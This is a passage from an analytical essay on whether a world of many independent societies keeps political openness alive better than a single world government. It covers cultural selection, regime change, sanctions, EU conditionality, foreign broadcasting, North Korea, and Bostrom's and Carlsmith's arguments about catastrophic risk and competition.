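In *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of assumptions and found that the advantage was fragile. Zollman had made the better option succeed 50.1 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. When the difference was larger, or when there were more scientists or more data in each round, restricting communication usually slowed learning without making it more reliable. They also noted that a group facing a hard problem can preserve disagreement without restricting communication. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient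 Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, list several ways to do this, including people's reluctance to change their habits. On this view, isolation helps only because it keeps different solutions in use for a while.

Good communication can also discourage people from experimenting at all, as Callander and Harstad found in their model of neighbouring states. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) similarly finds that people in a network explore less when they have more contacts to learn from. But in large random networks, the average person is no worse off with more connections, because knowledge spreads faster and this makes up for the lost experiments.

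Derex and Boyd changed only the pattern of contact, so they could be confident that it caused the difference between their groups. Historians of Europe can hardly ever be that confident about a cause. But the experiment left out most of what makes a society closed. Every player wanted a better remedy, saw its score at once and was free to copy it. Nobody profited from a bad remedy, punished people for proposing another or forbade visits. A government can do all three, and the effects of its policies may take decades to appear.

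The scale is also very different. Six people who see everything the others do can easily have too much contact. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues argue in *Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* that cities and countries usually have too little, since most of their people never meet, and that they gain from more connection. Derex and Boyd warn that small, isolated populations lose skills, which could not happen in their task. Derex, Perreault and Boyd later concluded in *Divide and conquer* (2018) that an intermediate amount of fragmentation works best. These results are a reason not to make every country adopt the same solution at once, but they give little support to closing borders.

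The board game Go provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* finds that after the Second World War, opening moves were most varied when players belonged to many small communities, and that variety fell as they joined fewer, larger ones. But more variety does not mean better play, and states would benefit from it only if they could tell which solutions were better.

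### How fast does selection work?

A group of societies could in principle correct errors even if none of them ever learned anything. Those with harmful customs would die out, and those with better ones would take their place. But this takes a long time, even where societies fail often.

Societies in the highlands of New Guinea failed at some of the highest rates on record. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Turchin cites the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt's estimate that 35 per cent of men among the Mae Enga people died from causes related to war. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1995) calculated from Meggitt's data that 18 per cent of Mae Enga clans went extinct in each 25-year generation. Extinction usually meant that the survivors scattered and joined other clans. From this and similar evidence, Soltis and his colleagues estimated that a single custom that helps a group would need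 at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread through such extinctions.

A useful custom would take a long time to spread if it did so only by helping clans survive. Suppose the custom halves a clan's risk of extinction, from 18 to 9 per cent per generation, and surviving clans divide at equal rates to replace the lost ones. The ratio of clans with the custom to clans without it then grows by a factor of 0.91/0.82, or about 1.11, each generation. If 10 per cent of clans start with the custom, it reaches half of them after about 21 generations, or 530 years. If 1 per cent start with it, this takes about 1,100 years.

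Modern states disappear far less often than Mae Enga clans did, so selection among them would presumably be even slower. Imitation is much faster and doesn't require any state to collapse. American states, for example, copied successful features of each other's child health insurance programs within a few years.

### Hanson on cultural drift

Robin Hanson, the economist who criticised MacAskill's proposal to limit competition among nations, thinks the world has lost too much of this slow selection. His argument in *Our Big Oops* applies to values and norms that people find hard to change on their own. He accepts that technology and business practices still improve quickly, because individuals and firms can try new ones by themselves.

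Hanson writes that three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures that were largely independent and reluctant to change. If one adopted harmful customs, famine, disease or war soon weakened it, and its neighbours took over. These cultures have since merged into a few hundred national ones and then, at least among elites, into a single world culture. Cultures now hardly ever die, because of peace and wealth, while activists keep changing their norms. Hanson therefore expects values to drift in harmful directions with little to stop them.

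His main evidence is falling birth rates, which he thinks will eventually shrink the economy and halt innovation. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers have doubled about every twenty years, could then dominate within a few centuries. He considers splitting the world into many insular cultures as a remedy, but thinks it would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation.

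*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a forum post, raises the question of from whose point of view this is a problem. If the Amish replaced today's liberal societies, selection would be working as it should. Hanson answered that people who value their culture have reason to keep it from being replaced, as Romans who liked theirs had reason to resist the rise of Christianity. That is reasonable, but in saying so he concedes that selection favours whatever survives and multiplies rather than what people value. He also lists democracy among the habits that may be spreading because selection has weakened, so stronger selection might not protect open societies.

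Another reply is that people can correct mistakes by investigation and argument, without waiting for a society to die. For example, almost every country adopted leaded petrol after it went on sale in the United States in 1923, and all of them later reversed that mistake. Researchers showed that it was poisoning people, and between 1976 and 1980, as Americans used less of it, the average level of lead in their blood fell by about 37 per cent. One government after another banned it, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars.

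Lead was an easier case than the ones Hanson worries about, because doctors could measure it in blood and almost everyone agreed that poisoning was bad. People disagree about how many children a society should have, or how much it should regulate business, and no measurement will settle these questions. Still, this is a reason to protect the freedom to argue about them, rather than to hope that the societies that survive war and famine will be the ones with better answers.

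Investigation and argument also require a government that permits them. When a government forbids them, they may depend on people in other countries. In 1948 Soviet leaders backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and universities dismissed geneticists and stopped teaching the subject. Biologists abroad continued their work, and in 1953 two of them worked out the structure of DNA. Soviet physicists and chemists who followed foreign research pressed for genetics to return, and it did after Nikita Khrushchev, who had protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

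## Can outsiders reopen a society that has closed itself?

The foreign biologists kept genetics alive without trying to change the Soviet government. But governments have often tried to open closed societies by invading them, punishing their rulers, offering them membership of an alliance or broadcasting to their people. The restoration claim depends largely on how often such efforts work.

### Regime change by force

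After 1945 the Allies occupied Germany and Japan, removed many officials and supervised the writing of new constitutions. West Germany and Japan went on to hold free elections for decades. Germans had no lawful means of removing Hitler, so West Germany is one of the clearest cases of outsiders restoring a society's ability to correct itself. President George W. Bush cited both countries when he argued for invading Iraq in 2003.

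In *Forced to Be Free* (2013), the political scientists Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten tested whether these cases were typical. They studied seventy twentieth-century cases in which one government removed another state's leader, by force or coercion, and left the state formally independent. The leaders that foreign powers remove often govern poor, unstable countries, where democracy would have had weak prospects anyway. Downes and Monten therefore compared these countries with similar ones whose leaders no foreign power had removed.

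In *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, Downes and Monten found that countries where outsiders imposed regime change made little more democratic progress than countries where they did not, and were no more likely to become consolidated democracies. They also found that democracies were no more successful as interveners than autocracies, and that the United States was no more successful than other democracies.

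Removing a dictator while leaving his institutions in place worked worst. The new leader often had few supporters at home, depended on the foreign power and was reluctant to risk an election. Foreign powers did better when they built new institutions, for instance by sponsoring elections, but only where conditions already favoured democracy. Downes and Monten name three: a developed economy, few ethnic or social divisions, and earlier experience of representative government.

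West Germany and Japan met all three. Both were industrialised and fairly homogeneous. Germany had been a parliamentary republic until 1933, and Japan had party governments in the 1920s. The Allied victory also restored democracy in France, Belgium and the Netherlands, but Germany had interrupted it there for only a few years. Iraq was poorer and deeply divided. The war there killed about 4,500 American troops and, on conservative estimates, more than 100,000 Iraqi civilians, yet after ten years Iraq was barely more democratic than before.

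In a review of the study, Peceny (2014, *Article Review 26*) objected that its definition leaves out many relevant cases. In El Salvador in the 1980s, for example, the United States pressed an allied government to liberalise without overthrowing it, and some countries became democracies after UN peacekeeping missions. Adding such cases might make intervention look better, though adding failures, such as American support for rebels in Angola, would make it look worse. Peceny also noted that efforts to build institutions had a clear positive association with democracy across all 6,618 observations, but a much weaker one when Downes and Monten compared only similar countries. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much institution-building helps, and it offers little support for the hope that removing a dictator will be enough.

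Failure can also leave a country worse off. More than 40 per cent of states that undergo foreign-imposed regime change have a civil war within ten years, according to Downes's essay *Regime Change Doesn't Work*. Downes and Monten point out that weak and poor states, which are the easiest to invade, are also the least likely to become democracies afterwards. Rich and cohesive states offer better prospects, but they can usually defend themselves. The Allies occupied Germany and Japan only after winning a world war that those two countries had started.

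### Sanctions against rulers

Sanctions are a cheaper way to put pressure on a government. After the embargo on Iraq in the 1990s caused great hardship, Western governments increasingly replaced broad embargoes with measures against particular people and industries, such as freezing officials' bank accounts and refusing them visas. *Re-examining the effects of Western sanctions on democracy and human rights* tests whether this change made sanctions better at promoting democracy.

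The study examines 60 cases from 1990 to 2021 in which the United Nations, the European Union or the United States imposed sanctions over democracy or human rights. It matches each case with countries that had the same recent history of sanctions, giving most weight to those with similar coups, disputed elections, protests, civil conflicts and relations with the West. Relative to these countries, the sanctioned ones scored about 0.06 lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 1 in the year sanctions began, and 0.08 lower a year later. Sanctions imposed from 2005 onwards had no better results than earlier ones.

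Most of that gap appeared in the first year, often the same year as the coup or rigged election that provoked the sanctions. Governments may be more likely to impose sanctions after the worst coups, and those countries might have done badly even without sanctions. The study controls for whether a coup occurred but cannot fully control for its severity. It is therefore stronger evidence that sanctions usually fail to restore democracy than that they damage it. An earlier study, *The Underestimated Effect of Democratic Sanctions*, found better results for sanctions designed specifically to promote democracy, but it covered a shorter period.

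Sanctions may do more when outsiders also help a ruler's opponents. *Countering autocratization from the outside* (Corda and Cassani, 2026) covers 29 episodes of democratic decline in Africa between 2000 and 2023. Neither sanctions nor aid for elections, parliaments, independent media and civic groups had a clear effect alone. But when donors imposed sanctions and also raised this aid by at least about 65 per cent in a year, the decline tended to reverse.

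In the study's main model, the yearly change in democracy is about 0.05 better, on the same scale from 0 to 1, when donors combine sanctions with a 65 per cent rise in aid than when they do neither. It is about 0.09 worse when they impose sanctions and halve aid. Both figures come from a single straight line fitted to the data, so the estimate for cutting aid is not independent evidence that raising it helps. Donors may also give more when they can already see the opposition winning.

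Malawi shows how outside pressure and domestic opposition can work together. When President Bakili Muluzi tried to stay in office past his constitutional term limit in the early 2000s, major donors suspended payments to his government and redirected money to churches, trade unions and human rights groups that opposed him. These groups organised protests and built a broad coalition, and Muluzi's attempt failed.

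Malawi was still open enough for people to organise, and Corda and Cassani chose countries that were at least partly free when the decline began. When they added countries that were already fully authoritarian, the estimated effect of combining sanctions and aid shrank by about a third. In a fully closed society, donors may find no independent group to support.

### Conditions for joining the European Union

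The European Union (EU) could offer its formerly communist neighbours membership, which was more valuable than aid. A country that met the EU's conditions, including stable democratic institutions, could join a rich market and have a vote in running it. Schimmelfennig (2005) argues in *Strategic Calculation and International Socialization* that the conditions for joining the EU and NATO were necessary for lasting reform in those Central and Eastern European countries that had violated liberal norms.

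Slovakia is the best-known example. Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar used the security services against his opponents and ignored rulings of the constitutional court. In 1997 the European Commission judged Slovakia the only applicant to fail the political conditions for EU membership, and the EU began negotiations with several of Slovakia's neighbours but not with Slovakia. Foreign foundations helped pay for a campaign to get young people to vote, and the opposition won the 1998 election. Slovakia joined the EU in 2004.

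The offer worked because Slovaks wanted the membership that Mečiar was keeping from them and could still vote him out. Schimmelfennig (2007) found in a later article, *European Regional Organizations, Political Conditionality, and Democratic Transformation in Eastern Europe*, that only a credible promise of membership could persuade governments that violated democratic norms to comply, and that even this was not always enough. A ruler who expects to lose power, or to go to prison, if he allows a fair election may prefer to keep his country out.

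The promise also has to remain believable. Schimmelfennig and Ulrich Sedelmeier's *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe* re-examined the evidence from new members and from candidates in south-eastern Europe, and found that the credibility of the reward was still crucial. In the Western Balkans, where membership has seemed distant for many years, Richter and Wunsch's *How EU conditionality entrenches state capture in the Western Balkans* reports that governments have met more and more of the EU's formal conditions while liberal democracy has declined. Clingendael's *The EU as the region's not so activist main shareholder* adds that the EU has tacitly supported autocratic governments there for the sake of stability. When pro-democratic protests spread across Serbia in the first half of 2025, hardly any protesters carried EU flags.

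Once a country has joined, the EU can no longer use the offer of membership to influence it. It can suspend a member's voting rights, but only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently breached the EU's values. Poland and Hungary promised for years to protect each other from such a decision. The EU can also withhold money, which doesn't require unanimity. In 2022 it froze funds for Hungary because of concerns about corruption and public contracts under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán.

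Orbán stayed in office until 2026, when Péter Magyar replaced him after an election. The Commission released €4.2 billion after Magyar's government met its conditions (Zsiros, 2026, *Von der Leyen says Hungary ‘strengthened the rule of law’*). Orbán's opponents could campaign on getting the money released, but voters also had other reasons to reject him, including a weak economy. The freeze did not make Orbán change course, even though he ruled for more than three years after it began. Hungary was also never closed in the strict sense, because the opposition could still win elections.

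### News and entertainment from abroad

Foreign broadcasts reach people without their rulers' consent. During the Cold War, Western governments paid for radio stations to tell people in communist countries what their own media left out. Many scholars later credited these stations with helping to bring down communism, and thought West German television had been especially damaging to East Germany because it showed viewers how much better people lived in the West.

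In *Opium for the Masses*, Kern and Hainmueller (2009) tested this idea with a natural experiment. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but hills and distance blocked the signal in much of the Dresden district. The district resembled others in consumer spending, housing and pollution, and had voted much like them in 1946. Few people could move to get better reception, because housing was scarce and the state controlled jobs.

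The study used a survey of 3,564 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, from the winter of 1988–89. In the Dresden district 64 per cent never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent elsewhere. Comparing viewers with non-viewers could mislead, because people who disliked the regime might have been keener to watch. The study instead compared the districts, and scaled up the difference between them because location determined whether a person watched for only about 62 per cent of people.

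West German television made East Germans more satisfied with their regime. It raised agreement with statements such as "I feel closely attached to East Germany" by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller attribute this mainly to entertainment. Viewers were more satisfied with their free time, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that Western programmes made a dull life easier to bear.

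Exit-visa records, which do not rely on survey answers, support the same conclusion. People in the parts of the Dresden district without West German television applied to leave at more than twice the rate of people in the parts that had it. Officials in the town of Weissenberg told the government that residents had become more content after illegally installing a satellite dish and had all withdrawn their applications to emigrate. In August 1988 the leadership legalised most private dishes.

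The study measured the effect of television in a period when few people expected the regime to fall. Television also carried news of the emigration and protests of 1989, but Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Kern (2015) found no sign that protests were more common that year in areas with better reception of West German channels. People without these channels may have heard the same news from friends or on the radio.

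Broadcasts from abroad strengthened resistance in occupied Italy during the Second World War. Stefano Gagliarducci and colleagues (2020) compared months when sunspots improved the BBC's radio signal with months when they weakened it, and found more partisan attacks on German and fascist forces when Italians could hear it better. Unlike many young East Germans, who mainly wanted entertainment, Italian listeners wanted news of the war, and the BBC helped them coordinate.

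An experiment in China confirms that access to foreign news does little unless people want to read it. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave Beijing students free software to avoid censorship, which had almost no effect by itself. When they also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, many continued afterwards and became more critical of the government. But honest news about other countries can also help a government by correcting overly favourable rumours about them. *Information from Abroad* describes a survey experiment with 1,200 Chinese internet users, in which people who chose to read relatively positive foreign news about other countries could end up with a better opinion of China.

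### North Korea

North Korea shows that a closed society can stay closed beside a flourishing neighbour. South Korea shares its language, became a democracy in 1987 and has an income per head roughly thirty times as high. It treats every North Korean who arrives as a citizen, as West Germany did with East Germans. But only about 34,000 North Koreans, out of a population of some 26 million, have reached the South since the 1990s.

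Land mines and troops make North Korea's border with South Korea almost impassable, so most people who escape first cross into China, which sends back those it catches. North Korea closed its borders in 2020 because of Covid-19, then built more fences and ordered guards to shoot people who came near. The number of North Koreans arriving in South Korea fell from 2,914 in 2009 to 63 in 2021.

The government also tries to keep out foreign news. It permits only radios and televisions fixed to state channels, jams foreign stations and allows very few people to use the internet. Smugglers have still brought in many South Korean films and dramas. A 2020 law punishes watching them with up to fifteen years of forced labour and allows the death penalty for large-scale distributors, and a 2023 law forbids people to speak in a South Korean way. The rulers probably set such harsh punishments because the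 shared language makes South Korean culture easy to understand.

Invading North Korea would be extremely dangerous. For decades before its first nuclear test in 2006, it deterred attack with artillery that could shell Seoul, about 50 kilometres from the border. Nuclear weapons made this deterrent more secure and extended the threat to Japan and the United States.

Outside patrons have kept North Korea's regime in power. Chinese troops saved it from defeat in 1950, and China now accounts for nearly all of its recorded trade. The collapse of the Soviet Union ended an important source of aid and contributed to a famine in the 1990s that killed at least several hundred thousand people, yet the government survived. North Korea has sent Russia shells and soldiers for its war in Ukraine, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea.

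South Korea has also tried friendlier contact. From 2004 to 2016 its companies ran factories at Kaesong, just inside North Korea, that eventually employed more than 50,000 North Koreans. The regime earned foreign currency and kept the workers under close supervision. Neither this contact nor decades of sanctions has given North Koreans any lawful way to remove their rulers. East Germany's rulers lost their Soviet protection and their closed border within a few months, whereas North Korea's rulers still have patrons and a border that few can cross.

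### How outsiders keep societies closed

Autocracies also help one another in emergencies. In 2011 Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates sent more than a thousand soldiers and police to Bahrain, whose monarchy then crushed a mass protest movement. After Alexander Lukashenko claimed an implausible election victory in Belarus in 2020, hundreds of thousands protested. Russia lent him money and said it had police ready to intervene, and he stayed in power despite Western sanctions.

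Corda and Cassani measured African countries' trade with China, Russia, Türkiye, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and found no clear link between that trade and how fast democracy declined. But trade is a poor measure of the support that matters most to a ruler in danger, such as weapons, troops or an emergency loan.

Closed states can also influence elections in open ones. Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) compared parts of Ukraine that could and could not receive Russian television, and found that the broadcasts increased votes for pro-Russian parties in 2014, mainly by persuading people who already sympathised with Russia. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) found that Russian accounts on Twitter had no measurable effect on voters in the 2016 American election, because a small group of strongly Republican users accounted for most of the exposure. Propaganda from closed states,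 like news from open ones, depends on a willing audience. Closed states can also use force, as Russia did when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

Democracies have closed other societies too. Downes and Monten mention the American-backed coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973, which overthrew elected presidents. Augusto Pinochet then ruled Chile for almost 17 years. In the model of reopening and closure from an earlier section, only closed societies close others, which is too favourable to open ones.

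### How often do outsiders succeed?

Force has reopened a few closed societies, but in the twentieth century it usually failed to bring lasting democracy. It worked best in countries that already had the economy and political experience to sustain democracy. Sanctions alone have a poor record. Donors combined sanctions with aid for democracy in about 40 per cent of the African episodes that Corda and Cassani studied, and democracy improved in roughly 56 per cent of the relevant yearly observations. The promise of EU membership had the best record, but it helped only a few neighbouring countries, nearly all of which already held competitive elections.

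In most of these successes, people inside the society could still help to reopen it. Among societies that were closed in the strict sense, the best-documented successes followed military defeat. Closed societies have also opened after losing a foreign protector, as in Eastern Europe in 1989, but the protector withdrew its support for its own reasons.

The earlier model gave every closed society the same chance of reopening. If instead one closure in ten produced a state like North Korea, which outsiders cannot reopen, some societies would stay closed permanently. With a closing rate of 0.2 per century and 75 per cent of societies open, each society would at first have about a 1.5 per cent chance per century of closing for good. The permanently closed societies would accumulate, leaving fewer open ones to help the rest.

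## Is a world of many societies safer than one with a single authority?

Separate states have rarely managed to reopen a closed society, and a world government might do better. Congress and federal officials could force Mississippi to register Black voters because they had legal authority there, and a democratic world government would have that authority everywhere. It could also stop its members from fighting one another. But if the world government itself became closed, no open society would exist outside it.

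### The case against a world state

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant wanted to abolish war, yet he preferred a dangerous world of separate states to a single empire. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws weaken as a government's territory grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" that destroys the beginnings of good and then collapses into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion would keep peoples apart. These differences lead to hatred and war at first, but he expected civilised peoples to reach a peace based on lively competition, rather than on the exhaustion that a despot imposes on everyone.

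Kant accepted the idea of a world state in principle. Elsewhere in *Perpetual Peace*, he wrote that states ought to give up their lawless freedom, as individuals do, and form a growing state of nations. Because states refuse to do this, he proposed an alliance that would prevent war without making laws for its members. He also wanted a rule against interfering by force in another state's constitution. A league with this rule would protect the independence on which the survival claim depends, but it would also forbid reopening a closed society by force.

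Kant's reason for expecting a world despotism to collapse is weaker now that a government can watch and instruct its officials on the other side of the planet. In his 2008 book chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", the economist Bryan Caplan worried about a lasting despotism and asked how past totalitarian regimes, which tried to control nearly every part of life, had ended. Nazi Germany lost a war. The Soviet Union and China changed after their most committed leaders died and less committed ones succeeded them. Caplan thought free countries had contributed to these changes, because a regime that had to keep up with them also had to expose its future leaders to foreign ideas.

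A totalitarian world state would have no rivals. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* quotes Caplan's argument that such a state could stagnate without falling behind, and that stagnation might even make it more stable. Its rulers could avoid all change, which is easier than working out which changes would threaten them.

Caplan's chapter estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. On the blog Econlib (2008), he lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if only one country remains. He acknowledged that these are guesses. The 250-fold difference also exaggerates how much protection separate countries give, because a single country might remain as a result of a totalitarian power conquering all the others.

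Ilya Somin, who values people's freedom to choose a government by moving, objects to world government because nobody could leave it. In an essay for the Cato Institute, he accepts that people could still vote out a democratic world government, but he doubts that it would stay democratic, because most of its citizens would have little or no experience of democracy. He imagines a world government with a 1 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The risk over a century would be about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). Somin gives it as 37 per cent, which is the chance that it stays democratic.

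Somin adds that a world government would have all the nuclear weapons. Nuclear states now hesitate to use theirs because others might retaliate, but a world tyranny could destroy a rebellious city without that risk. Still, he thinks that if a world government were formed, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent.

He also concedes that a world government might open the borders between its regions. This would be a large gain for the many people whom few countries would admit today. The choice is between a right to leave that many people cannot use and a wider freedom of movement that one government could take away from everyone at once.

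Robin Hanson suggests that a world government might decay even if nobody captured it. In *Will World Government Rot?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that software, legal codes, firms and empires tend to grow more tangled and rigid with age. Industries with many competing firms keep innovating, as do whole ecosystems, although their individual members decline and die. Hanson asks whether global governance would grow rigid like an aging firm or keep innovating like a competitive industry, and he leaves the question open. He also lists benefits of global governance, including more trade and fewer wars.

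The best evidence Hanson cites is a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries after its founding and then levelled off. But those states had neighbours who could exploit their weakness, and a world state would have none. In *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson adds that past governments may have left room for competition only because they were not competent enough to replace it. If so, better government could remove more of the competition that, in his view, keeps cultures from drifting.

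If world governments decay, a world tyranny might end, but an open society would not necessarily follow. Tim Worstall, commenting on an extract from Caplan's chapter on Econlib (2005), pointed to ancient Egypt as a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure to change. Egypt's central government in fact broke down several times, as Kant and Hanson might have predicted, but each time new kings eventually restored much the same system.

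### Problems that separate states may not solve

One argument for a single authority is that it could stop rival states from doing things that leave them all worse off. In an arms race, each state builds weapons because the others do, and all of them spend money on them even if they never fight. In a race to settle space, each might burn up resources merely to arrive first. Bostrom argued that a single authority, which he called a singleton, could prevent both. It could also stop a state or small group with a sudden technological lead from harming everyone else or seizing most of the world's resources, and it could stop evolutionary pressures from changing humanity in ways that nobody wants.

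Somin replies that a few large powers can solve most global problems by agreement. Each knows that the agreement will fail without its help, so none can leave the work to the others. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, for instance, greatly reduced the pollution that was destroying the ozone layer. This reply works well for greenhouse gases, because a small country that refuses to cooperate does little damage. It works less well for weapons, because a country that secretly breaks the agreement may gain a decisive advantage.

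Even rivals who agree about their relative strength may be unable to make a deal. Assadi describes two countries that both think the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by giving the first country 60 per cent of the disputed resources. But those resources would make it stronger, and it might then demand more, so the second country may prefer to fight while it still can. No international court can reliably hold the first country to a promise not to demand more.

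Countries might deposit money they would lose if they broke a treaty, or build machines together to enforce it. But they would have to trust the machines. In a 2015 programming contest, entrants wrote software to check warheads under an imaginary disarmament treaty. The software had to look correct but secretly give false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country pretend to dismantle weapons it had kept.

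In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers dangers that could defeat even a firm agreement among the large powers. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom thinks this difficulty was only luck, and asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. A government could ban nuclear physics, but the ban would make people curious about why, and scientists in other countries would discover the secret anyway. Governments might then confiscate glass and batteries and search people's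 homes, while survivors fled the cities.

His hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of the world's output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

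- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when countries' vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to his paper, he calls protection against such dangers a considerable reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance, but only in rough proportion to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

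Dangers of this kind reverse the usual argument for redundancy, because a single society can release a weapon that destroys everyone, while the survival claim fails only if all the societies close. Suppose each society has, as before, an independent 20 per cent chance of closing during a century, and a separate chance *d* of destroying civilisation. With *n* societies, the chance of avoiding both disasters is (1 − *d*)^*n* × (1 − 0.2^*n*). The table gives the chance that at least one of the two disasters happens.

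| Number of societies | Each has a 1% chance of destroying civilisation | Each has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 20.1% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 18.1% |

The safest number is three in the first case and five in the second. With these invented figures, a handful of societies is much safer than one, and far safer than two hundred. The calculation assumes that every society has the dangerous weapon. If most were prevented from having it, many more societies could exist safely.

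The table does not apply to a weapon that anyone can build at home. The number of potential bomb-makers is the same whether the world has one government or two hundred, and safety depends on whether the police can stop all of them. Separate states could do this if they all had effective police, but one state's failure could doom the rest. A world government would not have to rely on the least careful state, but it would need surveillance of everyone, which Bostrom elsewhere named among the technologies that could make a bad singleton permanent.

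### Competition and values

Rival societies could also avoid every disaster and still end up with a future that almost none of their members would have chosen. Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, and his main historical example is farming. Early farmers were less healthy and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land could support more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, and farming spread without anyone deciding that humanity should live this way.

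Assadi thinks people today may underestimate such pressures. Many countries keep practices that put them at a disadvantage, and they can do so because most people live well above subsistence. Technology also changes too fast for any single way of life to displace the rest. If growth slowed and population caught up with resources, competition could again determine more of what survives.

In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates two problems that people often confuse. One is arms races and other wasteful contests, which leave all participants worse off and so give everyone a reason to cooperate in ending them. The other, harder problem arises when some values give their holders a lasting advantage.

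Carlsmith doubts that those with good values can always avoid a disadvantage by copying whatever strategies work and using the proceeds for better ends. He imagines "locusts", beings that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something else would either fall behind or have to waste it too. The locusts would have no interest in an agreement to slow down, because they want the expansion itself.

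Less exotic competitors may also gain an advantage by lying, exploiting people, ignoring the suffering they cause or avoiding the expense of protecting the weak. Carlsmith warns that roughly a century of success for liberal societies is weak evidence about which political systems are the most competitive. This matters for the survival claim because closed societies might eventually outcompete open ones without invading them.

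Assadi names three things that could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage for defence, which would let communities ignore their competitors. If a future with none of these is bound to be evolutionary, its probability must be at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier protections are missing. Someone who puts each at 50 per cent has to accept at least a 12.5 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. To bring that minimum below 1 per cent, they would have to be nearly 80 per cent confident of each protection. The calculation depends heavily on its first assumption, because slower competition or persistent customs might preserve some choice even without the three protections.

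Competition does not always produce bad values. Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, argues that human values came from the harsh competition that shaped all complex life. Carlsmith allows that a world of locusts might contain consciousness, knowledge and some cooperation. But humans evolved among others of roughly equal strength whose help they needed, so their history gives less reason to expect the strong to be kind to people who have nothing to offer them.

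Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require some limits on competition, at least to keep locust-like values from becoming powerful. This also frightens him, because enforcing those limits would mean controlling what new agents may want and how fast they may grow. An authority with that power could also forbid the criticism by which a society finds its mistakes. Banning a few clearly destructive aims would carry less of this risk than choosing everyone's values.

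### Attack and defence

Whether many powers can coexist depends partly on how hard they are to conquer. The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote that attack has the advantage when destroying another country's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. Countries then have a reason to strike first, and even a country that wants peace may frighten its neighbours by arming.

Suppose there are ten equally strong states, and an attacker must be 1.5 times as strong as a defender to win. At first, no state can conquer another. But if one gains a neighbour through a revolution or a royal marriage, it becomes twice as strong as each of the rest. It can then conquer them one at a time, growing stronger each time, unless they defend one another. If an attacker had to be three times as strong, the enlarged state would still be too weak to conquer any of the others.

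A small change in the balance can therefore decide whether many states survive or one absorbs them all. Assadi gives the example of a nuclear power that suddenly learns to block its rivals' missiles. It might be able to conquer the world without becoming any richer.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, since they can then deter each other with small armies. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because they need large armies to keep the peace and their wars are long and destructive. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are more likely but quicker and smaller, so the states do better than when attack has a moderate advantage.

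This result concerns the cost of arms and war. It does not show that easy conquest is safe for a world of many societies. A quick war may kill fewer people than a long one but still eliminate a state, and a series of quick conquests could end with a single ruler.

Strong defence supports the survival claim but often weakens the restoration claim. The artillery and nuclear weapons that protect North Korea from invasion also protect its government from outsiders who might reopen the country. A country that is safe from conquest can still be destroyed. Nuclear missiles make a country very hard to occupy, but it can destroy other countries' cities and they can destroy its own. A world with secure borders could therefore still be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense.

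### How many people should hold power?

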